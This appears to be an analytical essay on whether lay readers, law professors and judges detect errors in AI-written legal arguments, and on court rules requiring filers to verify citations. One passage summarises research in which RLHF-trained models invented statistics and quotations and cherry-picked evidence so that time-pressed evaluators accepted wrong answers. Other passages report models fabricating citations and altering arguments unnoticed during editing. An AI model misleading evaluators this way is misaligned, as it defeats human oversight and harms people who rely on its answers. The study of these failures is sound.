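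The published examples suggest that inaccurate advice could have practical consequences. In one question, a council has refused permission for a coloured metal fence and insists on plain timber. ChatGPT-4o advised complying with the council's directives or looking for alternatives. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, a person who followed the model's advice could give up a fence the law allows.

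Another question concerned a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT-4o repeated that name and based its answer on it, while the lawyer inferred that the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. A reader could notice that the two answers differ in style without knowing which statute applies.

Suppose a model writes ten answers, two of them wrong, and a lawyer writes ten, one of them wrong. A reader who can tell who wrote each answer still doesn't know which three are wrong. If she rejects all the model's answers and accepts all the lawyer's, she avoids two errors but discards eight correct answers and accepts one wrong one. Knowing the author helps her only if it prompts her to check the answers and she is able to check them.

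Schneiders and colleagues propose short training sessions to help the public distinguish human from machine-written text. Such training might raise the 0.59 score, but it would not teach people to look for section 12(2). A court may also not need to work out whether a machine wrote a filing, because some filers disclose that they used AI. The distinction between identifying a text's source and judging its reasoning also matters in studies that ask legal experts which of two texts they prefer.

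### How lay people check legal advice

People who cannot judge an argument can still look for outside confirmation. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a representative American survey of 1,503 people, in which many respondents said they check AI output, for example against other online resources. But people may overstate how often they check, and the survey covered AI output in general rather than legal reasoning specifically.

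Owens and colleagues collected 153 Reddit posts, written between January 2023 and January 2026, in which people described using a language model on their own legal matter. Only 17.3% of the posts mentioned an independent check, such as asking a professional, consulting an authoritative source or comparing several models. In 30 threads, the user asked the Reddit community about the advice while the answers could still affect the next step. Most posts mentioned neither. Some users may have checked without writing about it, and people who post on Reddit may not resemble other litigants.

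It is also uncertain how well the checks work. Fifteen users compared the answers of several models, and one described making the models "argue with each other". Comparing answers can expose an invented case if only one model produces it. It is less likely to expose an outdated rule such as the one in *Nairn v. Stott*, because several models can draw on the same old sources.

Owens and colleagues argue that lay users cannot assess whether legal advice is correct, because that takes the expertise they lacked when they turned to the model. In the researchers' view, users instead judge the advice by whether it looks lawyer-like, specific, and reassuring. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* adds that a litigant may find a wrong answer especially credible when it matches a popular but mistaken legal theory she already believes. Neither work tested how many errors lay people catch.

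The argument is plausible for some errors but too strong for others. The tenant needs no legal training to look up *Brandt* or to question the inference from the landlord's silence. Training probably helps most in spotting the misgrounded citation of *Lowe v. Carver* and the omission of *Reyes v. Lunt*.

A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for checking its answer. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer AI systems on 60 questions about Indian contract law, asking each for a verdict and a confidence score out of 10. On 19 questions, Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9. Perplexity did so on nine and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, on four. The systems had to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised their confidence scores. Lay users may not phrase questions that way, but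 they also want a definite answer.

John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students, who have more training than most litigants. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their habit of verifying at 4.2 out of 5 on average, against 2.8 for those who had come across none. Bad experiences may teach people to check, or students who check more may find more fabrications. A survey at a single point in time cannot separate these explanations. A litigant with only one lawsuit may have no earlier mistake to learn from.

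### Persuasion and correctness outside the law

Research on other subjects gives some reason to doubt that lay readers notice false claims in fluent text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations, though no experiment concerned legal arguments. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

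The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. After being coached against the AI system that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and speed.

The number of claims seems to explain much of the advantage. Without the limits, AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. Across human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a persuader's messages was almost uncorrelated with the participant's sense that the persuader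 had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05).

For legal readers, the failure to notice false claims is more relevant than the size of the opinion change. A policy position has no correct answer, so a person who moved 10 points towards one did not necessarily make a mistake. The participants also heard only one side, in a fast exchange, whereas a magistrate usually hears both sides. A litigant chatting with a language model about her deposit is in a position more like theirs. The effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, but many legal deadlines expire sooner.

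An older study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), looked directly at wrong answers. It examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is then trained to earn high predicted ratings. The worry is that it can do this by sounding right even when it is wrong.

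Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, and showed them a model's argument for one of the answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too many to read closely in that time. The study compared evaluators' decisions before and after the model was trained, on questions the model got wrong both times. Evaluators accepted the wrong answer 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% afterwards. With a different scoring model, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Random guessing would have given a rate of about 50%, so evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. In a separate test with ten minutes per item, student programmers accepted 29.6% of faulty programs before the model was trained and 47.9% afterwards.

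The trained model made its wrong answers harder to catch in ways that would also work in a legal brief. It invented statistics and quotations that looked authoritative, picked out passages that seemed to support its answer, and kept its argument consistent. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and evaluators noticed.

But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) give good reasons to doubt the paper's explanation in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that, in 86–88% of cases, the model did not receive enough text to work out the correct answer. The scoring model did not see the passage at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. When they corrected these problems in one of the three setups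 and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The original authors told them that the limited information was part of the design.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. Their critique therefore weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but does little to challenge the finding that evaluators made mistakes. Evaluators working under time pressure accepted most of the wrong answers that came with a coherent argument, regardless of why the model wrote that way. It is unknown how far this applies to a magistrate who has an afternoon to decide and an adviser to consult.

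### What a test with planted errors would need

To measure how well people detect errors, researchers have to know where the errors are, and the simplest way to know is to insert them deliberately. No published study appears to have done this with legal arguments and lay readers.

The closest study is *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 450 people on reporting illegal social media posts. European Union law requires such reports to explain why a post is illegal. Participants read a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and chose the provision of German criminal law that each illegal post broke. One group had no AI help, another saw a single recommended provision with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. Both AI groups received correct advice on one illegal post and planted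 errors on the other. The errors included a closely related but wrong provision, such as incitement instead of hate speech, and an irrelevant one.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than people who saw one recommendation. A single recommendation made decisions faster when it was correct, but it didn't improve, and sometimes worsened, the reasons people wrote in their reports. So the way an AI system presents its advice can affect how many of its errors people accept. But choosing a provision from a list is much easier than judging a brief, because the correct answer is already on the screen.

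A direct test could start with 14 short legal arguments that specialist lawyers have confirmed are sound. The researchers would prepare a second version of each with one planted error, using each of the seven error types from the invented deposit paragraph twice. Every reader would see seven sound arguments and seven flawed ones, with one error of each type, but never both versions of the same argument. Lawyers would write half the arguments and a language model the other half, with equal numbers of errors in each half, so recognising the author would not help readers find the errors.

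The readers should include magistrates, lay tribunal members and litigants, with a comparison group of lawyers. Some would get only the text, and others would also get the cited authorities and a searchable database. They would decide whether to accept each argument, mark the sentence they thought was wrong, and be paid for correct decisions. With 200 readers per group, the margin of error on the detection rate for each type of error would be about 7 percentage points, or somewhat wider because many readers would judge the same arguments.

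The researchers would also have to count how often readers rejected sound arguments, because a reader who rejected every argument would catch every error without being able to tell sound arguments from flawed ones. If lay readers found the invalid inferences but missed the misgrounded citations even with the cases in front of them, courts could have their legal advisers check the citations. If readers rejected sound and flawed arguments equally often, warning them to be more careful might only lead them to reject more of both.

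## Whether lawyers, law professors and judges can tell

Legal training should help people catch errors that lay readers are likely to miss, such as citations that do not support the claims they are attached to, but the evidence is mixed. Experts who chose quickly between two short answers usually preferred the machine-written one, while other experts who graded long machine-written texts against the law failed all of them.

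### Professors who preferred the models' answers

For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) worked with 16 professors from 14 American law schools who all taught first-year contract law from the same textbook. Each professor submitted eight questions of the sort students ask after class. The researchers chose 40, ten each about particular cases or statutes, legal doctrines, the policy behind rules, and invented facts. In one invented scenario, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz Island, then shouts "I revoke!" through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there. The question is whether the winner is still entitled to the prize.

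Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written. The researchers asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research where possible. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM could search the casebook. The researchers told both systems to aim for about 90 words, the average length of the sample answers the professors had submitted with their questions.

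The professors then rated the answers. For each choice, a professor saw a question with two unlabelled answers and picked the one they would rather give a student. They never rated their own answers and could not declare a tie. They could flag an answer as bad enough to harm a student's learning. Together they made 2,918 choices.

The models won about 75% of their comparisons with professors. All 16 raters preferred the models overall, and the least enthusiastic rater picked them 56% of the time. Individual professors' answers won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the models, so the best professors roughly matched the models. Gemini's win rate was almost as high on invented scenarios (74%) as on questions about a case or statute (77%), so its advantage was not limited to recalling facts.

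Raters also flagged the models' answers as harmful less often than the professors' answers. On average, 3.53% of the raters who saw a model's answer flagged it, compared with 12.06% for a professor's answer. The rate for individual professors varied widely, from 1% to almost 40%.

Salinas and colleagues argue that the raters were applying a shared professional standard. When several professors saw the same pair of answers, one by Gemini and one by a colleague, any two of them agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on questions about a case or statute, and 65% on the other two types. They compare these figures with the lowest agreement arithmetically possible given how often the model won. Exceeding that minimum is weak evidence of a shared standard, because agreement can never fall below it.

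A stricter comparison is with professors who choose at random, each picking Gemini's answer 76% of the time. Two such professors would agree about 64% of the time (0.76 × 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.24). Only the agreement on policy questions is well above that. The paper also has better evidence of a shared standard. Raters were more likely to choose a professor's answer over a model's if the other raters had also favoured that answer, which random choice would not produce.

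The professors had time to rate only two systems, so the researchers used an AI evaluator, Meta's Llama-4 Maverick, to rank nine more. They first tested it on 754 pairs of answers that the professors had rated. Its choices matched the majority's as often as those of the professor who agreed with the majority most. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, followed by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model finished above the professors' average. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking shows what these professors would probably prefer, and to the extent that the evaluator predicts their preferences well, it will also repeat their mistakes.

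### How much of the preference was style

The researchers measured seven features of each answer's wording and tested which predicted a win. Length was the strongest predictor. An answer longer by one standard deviation, a measure of how much lengths typically varied, had nearly twice the odds of winning. Answers that were harder to read also won more often, much as the British public in the ChatGPT-4o experiments preferred the less readable advice. A confident tone had no clear effect.

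Salinas and colleagues reply that style explains only part of the preference. They used the seven features to predict how often the models should win, then sorted the comparisons into ten groups by that prediction. The models consistently won more often than predicted, and the difference was largest in the group where their predicted chance of winning was lowest. They conclude that the content of the answers probably explains some of the advantage.

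That is good evidence that the models didn't win merely by writing more, but weaker evidence that they got the law right. The seven features are based on words and sentence patterns, so they miss some of what affects how a text reads, such as whether each sentence leads naturally to the next. An answer can also win on content by covering more points, even if some are wrong, as the political persuasion experiments suggest.

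### What the professors did not have to decide

Nobody graded the answers for correctness. The researchers asked professors to consider clarity, doctrinal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, and then to go with their overall judgement. The researchers wanted to study legal judgement, where two opposite answers can both be good. That suits a question about why courts disfavour punitive damages in contract cases. But the professors who wrote the 40 questions supplied a sample answer to each and marked 24, including the one about the swimmers, as having a clear answer. The researchers could have graded the answers to those 24 questions as right or wrong.

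The professors also worked quickly, averaging 45 seconds per comparison in trial runs, about the time it takes to read two 90-word answers once. The harm flags therefore count problems that an expert noticed on a quick reading. A low rate could mean that the models made few mistakes or that their mistakes were hard to see. The professors teach the subject every year, an advantage that a generalist judge often lacks, so they probably caught most serious errors.

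The professors competing against the model had three minutes and were asked not to look anything up, so the result is little evidence of how a model's work compares with a brief that took a lawyer two weeks. The sample was also small and perhaps unusual. The researchers invited 60 professors, and 16 took part. Of those 16, 38% taught at one of the 14 top-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of all 60.

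The professors did not have to guess who wrote each answer either, so the study does not show whether experts can recognise machine-written text.

### Examiners who gave no points for the law

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), Polish examiners faced a harder task. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, for example when a losing bidder claims that the winning bid broke the rules. Candidates for the Chamber must be qualified lawyers with five years' experience. In the written part of the entrance exam, they have two hours to draft a judgment on a set of facts.

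GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the much smaller Polish model Bielik 2.6 took the 2025 exam under the same time limits as the human candidates. The models could search statutes, official commentary and past decisions, while the candidates relied on memory. The real examining committee of experienced Chamber members and judges then graded the three judgments.

A candidate needs 50 points out of 100 to pass. GPT-4.1 got 37, Claude 30 and Bielik 8. All three got zero out of 30 for the use of legal provisions. The models cited articles that do not exist and applied real ones to the wrong issues. GPT-4.1 also discussed a legal problem that the facts did not raise. Claude reached a largely correct result, but its reasons contradicted each other. The committee said it would have disqualified all three judgments for fundamental errors, whatever their scores.

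The committee rated the writing much more highly. GPT-4.1 and Claude each got 7 of the 10 points for language, although they lost two of the five points for legal terminology. Karp and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's text as nearly indistinguishable from a professional's, and report that the judgments at first seemed legally valid even to the committee. In the committee's words, GPT-4.1's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". GPT-4o, used as an AI evaluator, gave the three judgments between 85 and 90 points, even though it had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis.

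The study used a single case and one judgment from each model, and it reports no scores for human candidates. Karp and colleagues do not say that they hid the authorship from the committee, so low expectations may have affected the grades. Their account of one error is also inconsistent. They report that the committee faulted Claude for naming a single-member panel when the case needed three members, but faulted GPT-4.1 for naming several members when the case needed one. Even so, citing a nonexistent article is an error regardless of who grades it, and the scores were too far below the pass mark for a small bias to explain them.

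### Why the two groups of experts disagreed

The two studies differed in at least seven ways.

| | American professors | Polish committee |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the better of two answers | Award points for each criterion |
| Answer key | None in use | Official grading criteria |
| Length of text | About 90 words | A full judgment, over 3,500 words in Claude's case |
| Reading time | About 45 seconds per pair in trials | Not reported, but long enough for detailed comments |
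| Law | First-year contract law | Specialised procurement law |
| Models | Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM | GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6 |
| Authorship hidden | Yes | Not stated |

With this many differences, nobody can say how much each one contributed. The choice of models probably mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro works through intermediate steps before it answers, and in the AI evaluator's ranking, a smaller Gemini model did clearly better with that ability on than off. A 2026 model might pass the Polish exam. The subject probably mattered too, because models have far more text to learn from on American contract law than on Polish procurement.

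The committee's change of mind is the best clue to the effect of careful reading. Its members first thought the judgments looked valid, then found them full of errors. Only their reading had changed, since the models, the law and the length of the texts were the same. This is a remark in a paper rather than a measurement, but it suggests that experts can find the errors if they read for them, and that their first impression is unreliable.

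For a 90-word answer on familiar law, a first impression may be good enough. A brief is much more like the Polish judgments, because it is long and depends on particular provisions. A judge who reads it quickly may form only the favorable impression that the committee had at first.

### Whether good writers notice when AI makes their work worse

People who are good at legal reasoning may not be good at recognising it. The contracts professors whose own answers won most often were not noticeably better than the others at picking out their colleagues' strong answers.

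Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota published the trial in April 2026. About 100 second- and third-year students acted as junior lawyers working on an unfamiliar question, whether restrictions attached to goods can bind later owners. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's account that quotes the paper at length, describes four tasks. The students had up to 75 minutes to write a memo combining five sources into one statement of the law, then ten minutes to answer six multiple-choice questions without their materials. They then had an hour to write a second memo applying the law to a client's facts, and 20 minutes to revise it.

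The researchers randomly chose half the students to use Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first memo. Nobody could use AI for the multiple-choice questions or for writing the second memo, and everybody used it for the revision.

The early results favoured AI. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, students who used AI for the first memo produced work that was 50% to 70% better, and finished faster. They also wrote better second memos, for which neither group had AI. The researchers had expected early help to leave students with a weaker grasp of the law. In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz attributes the result to AI helping students understand the legal framework.

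In the revision, by contrast, students with weak drafts often improved them with AI, but students with strong drafts sometimes made theirs worse. The paper describes the result in many cases as "a modest deterioration". Revising with AI means deciding whether each change the model proposes is an improvement. Some of the students who had just written the best analysis apparently accepted changes that weakened it, even though they knew their own memos better than a judge usually knows a brief.

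Schwarcz told Law360 that tiredness and time pressure may have contributed, since the revision came at the end and lasted only 20 minutes. Chance may also have contributed. A memo with a very high grade often got it partly because the grader was generous, so its next grade will tend to be lower even if the quality has not changed, and the reverse is true of a memo with a very low grade. The trial had no group that revised without AI, which would have shown how large this effect was.

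Earlier work makes it less likely that the pattern is only chance. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) gave students law school exams with and without GPT-4 and found that its effect depended heavily on how skilled the student already was. The Minnesota researchers advise lawyers to use AI where they can assess its reasoning themselves and to avoid it when they are tired or short of time, and judges with heavy caseloads are often both.

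### How a label changes lawyers' ratings

The contracts professors did not know which answers came from a model. Readers who know, or think they know, may respond quite differently. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (Harasta, Novotná and Savelka, 2024) tested this with 33 lawyers and 42 law students recruited through a Czech university and social media. The participants rated two one-page documents in which a debtor acknowledges a debt. People had written both, and both met the legal requirements. Each participant saw one document labelled "AI-generated document" and the other labelled "Human-crafted document". The researchers swapped the labels for half the participants.

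| Average rating out of 5 | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, all participants | 4.69 | 4.21 |
| Correctness, lawyers | 4.55 | 4.24 |
| Correctness, students | 4.81 | 4.19 |
| Language, all participants | 4.55 | 3.97 |
| Language, lawyers | 4.33 | 3.88 |
| Language, students | 4.71 | 4.05 |

The AI label lowered a document's ratings by about half a point on both scales. In direct comparisons, 35 participants rated the document with the human label as more correct, and seven chose the one with the AI label. Lawyers seemed less affected than students, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

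The participants' comments suggest that the label affected their taste more than their legal judgement. No participant said that either document failed the legal requirements, and 93% thought that AI systems would be able to produce such documents automatically. One participant called a paragraph "artificial" while conceding that it contained the same information as the human version. The label could also cancel out the participants' general preference for the longer document, which they rated about as correct as the shorter one when it carried the AI label (4.44 against 4.50).

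The design probably exaggerated the effect. Each participant saw both labels, in colour at the top and bottom of the page, and the scoring questions referred to the "AI-generated" document by that name. A judge may pay less attention to a short disclosure at the end of a brief. Neither document contained a legal error, so the experiment cannot show whether the label would have helped readers find one.

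### Whether a judge should discount a machine-written argument

Harasta and colleagues worry about a judge who rejects a rightful claim because a machine wrote the complaint. Their concern reflects a common view that a court should judge an argument only by its content. If *Harlow v. Pike* supports the tenant in the deposit case, she may rely on it even if ChatGPT found it.

Discounting AI-generated arguments would also be unfair. It would mainly hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer, and among them those who admit to using AI, since litigants who kept quiet would lose nothing. It might even favor the wrong source. The contracts professors flagged their colleagues' answers as harmful more than three times as often as the models' answers, so on short questions of that kind, a reader would have more reason to distrust the human.

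The argument for a discount is that judges cannot check everything, so they have to estimate how likely the unchecked parts of a brief are to be wrong, and who wrote the brief can be evidence for that estimate. Suppose that 2% of the citations in lawyers' own briefs are misgrounded, and 6% of those in machine-written briefs that nobody has reviewed. These rates are invented, since no one has measured them. If a judge reads ten of the forty citations in each brief and finds nothing wrong, she should still expect about 0.6 misgrounded citations among the other thirty in the lawyer's brief and about 1.8 in the machine-written one. A machine-written brief also lacks the evidence of effort that Mixon used to rely on.

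Both arguments are sound, but they support different responses. Higher error rates are a reason to check more of a machine-written brief, but not to give an argument less weight once the judge has read the cases and found that they support it. If she has read *Harlow* and section 12 and confirmed the dates, she learns nothing more about those points from knowing that ChatGPT was involved. That knowledge is still relevant to what she cannot confirm from the brief, such as whether the writer left out *Reyes v. Lunt*, which she would need a fresh search to check. Competent lawyers could disagree on the question of the wardrobe, so there is no error there for authorship to predict.

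Whether a competent person has checked a brief also matters more than who wrote the first draft. A judge can rely more on a lawyer who reads all forty cases cited in a machine-written draft than on one who writes every word herself and cites from memory. The label "AI-generated" alone does not show whether a lawyer has checked the brief.

Some objections to machine-written law do not depend on error rates. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law that AI systems write or substantially shape can have the legitimacy of human-made law, even if the systems copy human legal reasoning perfectly. Avery is concerned with court opinions and statutes. The objection hardly applies to a party's brief, which has no authority of its own because the judge is free to reject it, but it would apply if the judge copied the brief's argument into the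 ruling.

### The missing experiment with judges

None of these studies gave sitting judges legal arguments with planted errors and counted how many they found. The Polish committee came closest because it included judges, but its members were grading exam scripts and knew their job was to look for faults. No one had planted the errors, so there is no way to tell how many they missed.

Judges could do better or worse than the experts in these studies. Unlike the professors and the committee, a judge in most contested cases has an opposing brief that attacks the argument. Many judges also have to write down their reasons, which may force them to notice a step that does not follow. But most judges are generalists, which could make them worse at spotting errors than the experts were.

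An experiment with judges could also show whether they should be told that a machine wrote an argument. Researchers could adapt the test proposed for lay readers by attaching an AI label to a random half of the sound arguments and a random half of the flawed ones. If judges found more of the planted errors in labelled arguments, and accepted sound arguments equally often with or without the label, courts would have good reason to require disclosure. If the label mainly led judges to reject more sound arguments, which the Czech ratings suggest is possible, a court could have a clerk read the disclosure and check the citations, then give the judge an unlabelled copy.

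## Rules that make the filer verify

Some courts already make filers disclose their use of AI, although no experiment has shown how judges respond to such a disclosure. Others have rejected disclosure and make filers vouch for their citations instead. Under all these rules except outright bans, the filer's signature counts as a statement to the court, and a judge can punish the filer if that statement is false. The exact wording of the statement determines which errors break the rule.

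### What a signature already asserted

In American federal trial courts, a lawyer who files a paper certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, to the best of her knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", existing law supports her legal arguments or she has a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. She does not certify that the arguments are correct, a standard the losing lawyer would fail in almost every case.

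Rule 11 long predates language models, so judges had to decide what it requires of a lawyer who uses one to find cases. In the 2023 *Mata v Avianca sanctions order*, the judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of their filings.

*Park v. Kim* (2024) made the duty more specific. A lawyer had cited a nonexistent case that ChatGPT gave her, and the federal appeals court that covers New York referred her to its disciplinary panel. The court held that Rule 11 requires lawyers to at least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of, the legal authorities" they rely on. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla explained that lawyers must do this because a fake opinion is not existing law, and a lawyer who has not read her authorities cannot be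 sure that existing law supports her argument.

*Park* covers more than invented cases. A lawyer who read *Lowe v. Carver*, cited in the hypothetical paragraph about the rental deposit, would see that it concerns who holds a deposit after a sale. But she could read all her cases and still reason badly from them, and Rule 11 does not punish a weak argument unless it is frivolous.

A judge who suspects a violation can order the lawyer to show cause, that is, to explain why the judge should not sanction her. In Failla's circuit, a judge who starts the process this way must also find bad faith before sanctioning her. A lawyer acts in bad faith if she knew her citations were probably false and deliberately avoided finding out. The penalty can be no harsher than necessary to deter her and others from doing the same.

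English judges have recognised a similar duty without requiring a certificate. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. They listed the penalties already available, from a costs order to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. They also told the heads of law firms and barristers' practices to take practical steps to make lawyers comply, because guidance alone had not worked.

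### What the newer rules make filers assert

Many American courts have since written rules of their own, which differ in what they make the filer say.

| Rule | What the filer asserts | Filings covered |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | After a reasonable inquiry, existing law or a nonfrivolous argument for changing it supports the filer's legal arguments | All |
| Judge Wang's standing order, Colorado federal court | Whether anyone used generative AI, and if so, that a human reviewed the AI's wording for accuracy and every citation refers to a real authority | All |
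| Florida Rule 2.515(d)(2), June 2026 | The authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | All |
| Connecticut Section 4-9, June 2026 | The filer made "good faith, diligent efforts" to meet professional duties and state law | All |
| Tenth Circuit Rule 46.5, from January 2027 | A human independently verified that the authorities exist, that quotations and citations are accurate, that each authority supports its proposition, and that the filing meets the relevant rules and ethical duties | All |
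| Texas draft rules | The citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | All |
| New York Part 161, June 2026, and Illinois policy | Nothing about AI use, though existing duties to check still apply | None |

In *In re Amendments* (2026), the Florida Supreme Court adopted a new clause about cited authorities that applies to both lawyers and unrepresented parties. The clause does not mention AI. The signer vouches for "good grounds" only to the best of her knowledge, but the new clause has no such limit. Read literally, it makes her certification false whenever a cited case does not exist, however carefully she checked, though judges may still decide not to punish her.

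The phrase "accurately cited" is less clear. It covers a wrong volume number and probably the false quotation from *Harlow v. Pike*. *Lowe* is a real case with a correct reference, but it never addressed the point it was cited for, and judges could reasonably disagree about whether such a case is "accurately cited". *Nairn v. Stott* is also real, but a higher court has overruled it. A Florida judge who wanted to punish a lawyer for citing it would probably have to rely on the older promise of "good grounds". A commentator in the NY Daily Record (2026) found it "surreal" to see the new wording on paper, because lawyers should obviously cite real cases.

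Steele (2026) reports that on 23 June Connecticut's judges began requiring lawyers and self-represented people to verify all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, with penalties that can end a case. But according to Mealey's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, by filing they represent only that they have made "good faith, diligent efforts" to comply with their obligations. A tenant who searched honestly for *Brandt v. Osei* and mistook a similarly named case for it could truthfully make that statement, but not the one Florida requires.

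The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and five other states, has the most demanding list. The final version applies equally whether or not anyone used AI, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026). Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, describes it as a rule for filings that use AI, which was true of the September draft.

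The draft was broader in one respect. It would have required a human to verify the accuracy of the filing's legal analysis, according to The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026). Baker Botts' list of the final requirements omits that item and has the filer certify that each authority supports its proposition. The National Law Review article had noted a difficulty with the broader requirement, since competent lawyers disagree about the law, and a lawyer can analyse it carefully and still lose.

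The Texas Supreme Court's draft is even narrower. Baker Botts notes that it does not cover whether a cited authority supports the proposition it is cited for. The court expected the change to take effect on 1 October 2026 but had issued no final order by the start of December.

Other courts think the existing duties are enough. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed an AI certificate in November 2023 and dropped it the following June. In February 2026 it used its existing powers to fine a lawyer $2,500 for failing to verify a brief written with AI and for not being candid about it. New York's Part 161 neither bans AI nor requires disclosure, according to The National Law Review, but restates lawyers' duty to keep fabricated authority out of their filings.

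Any such duty has to include reading the source, because confirming that a rule exists doesn't show that it is the right one. In its own notice, the Fifth Circuit reminded lawyers of their duties under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 6(b)(1)(B), a real provision about appeal forms in bankruptcy cases. The court meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on lawyer discipline, and has since corrected the notice. The National Law Review found no evidence that AI caused the mistake.

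### Whether filers should have to disclose AI use

Judge Nina Wang of the federal district court in Colorado requires more disclosure than any other rule in the table. Her *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign a certificate. The signers must have a human review any AI-generated wording, "even if later edited by a human". Federal trial courts in Nebraska and Hawaii also require disclosure, and some judges in Manhattan's state court want to know which program the lawyer used and for which passages.

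One litigant argued that a Colorado order of this kind violated the First Amendment by compelling him to speak, and also violated his rights to due process and equal protection. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reported in April that the judge rejected all of these objections in a short ruling. The order appears to have been Wang's.

The best reason for disclosure is that it could help judges decide which filings to check most closely. Signing a certificate may also remind a careless lawyer to look up the cases she cites.

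Illinois's highest court has advised judges not to require disclosure, saying the existing conduct rules suffice. The guidance isn't binding, and several Illinois judges require disclosure anyway, according to The National Law Review. The Florida court called its local judges' disclosure orders "reasonable" but forbade them, objecting to the patchwork of rules they had created. It also forbade local certificates about the accuracy of filings, so Florida trial judges apparently can no longer demand a promise like the Tenth Circuit's, that each authority supports its proposition.

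Judges also learn less from disclosure as AI spreads into ordinary legal software. If nearly every lawyer uses a research service with AI features, nearly every certificate will report AI use. It is also hard to tell which uses matter. Read (2026) reports in *Attys Regret Unnoticed ChatGPT Errors In Conn. Court Filings* that lawyers who had to explain errors in two briefs to Connecticut's Supreme Court said ChatGPT had altered their legal arguments while helping them cut duplicate passages, meet the word limit and format the documents. A lawyer might honestly disclose "formatting only", giving the judge no reason to worry, and could still have filed a misstatement of law even if she had checked every citation before the last edit.

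A ban on AI avoids the question of what to disclose but raises a similar one about what is prohibited. Judge Sharon Coleman, of the federal court in Chicago, prohibits lawyers from using AI to "draft memoranda". The National Law Review points out that a lawyer could comply by using AI only for research, and still write a memorandum by hand that cites fake cases. The ban also doesn't address whether the cases support the argument, however the lawyer found them.

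On balance, a filer's statement about what she checked is more useful than one about which software she used. A judge can test the statement about checking by opening the cited case, and it also covers mistakes people make without AI.

### Real cases with mischaracterised holdings

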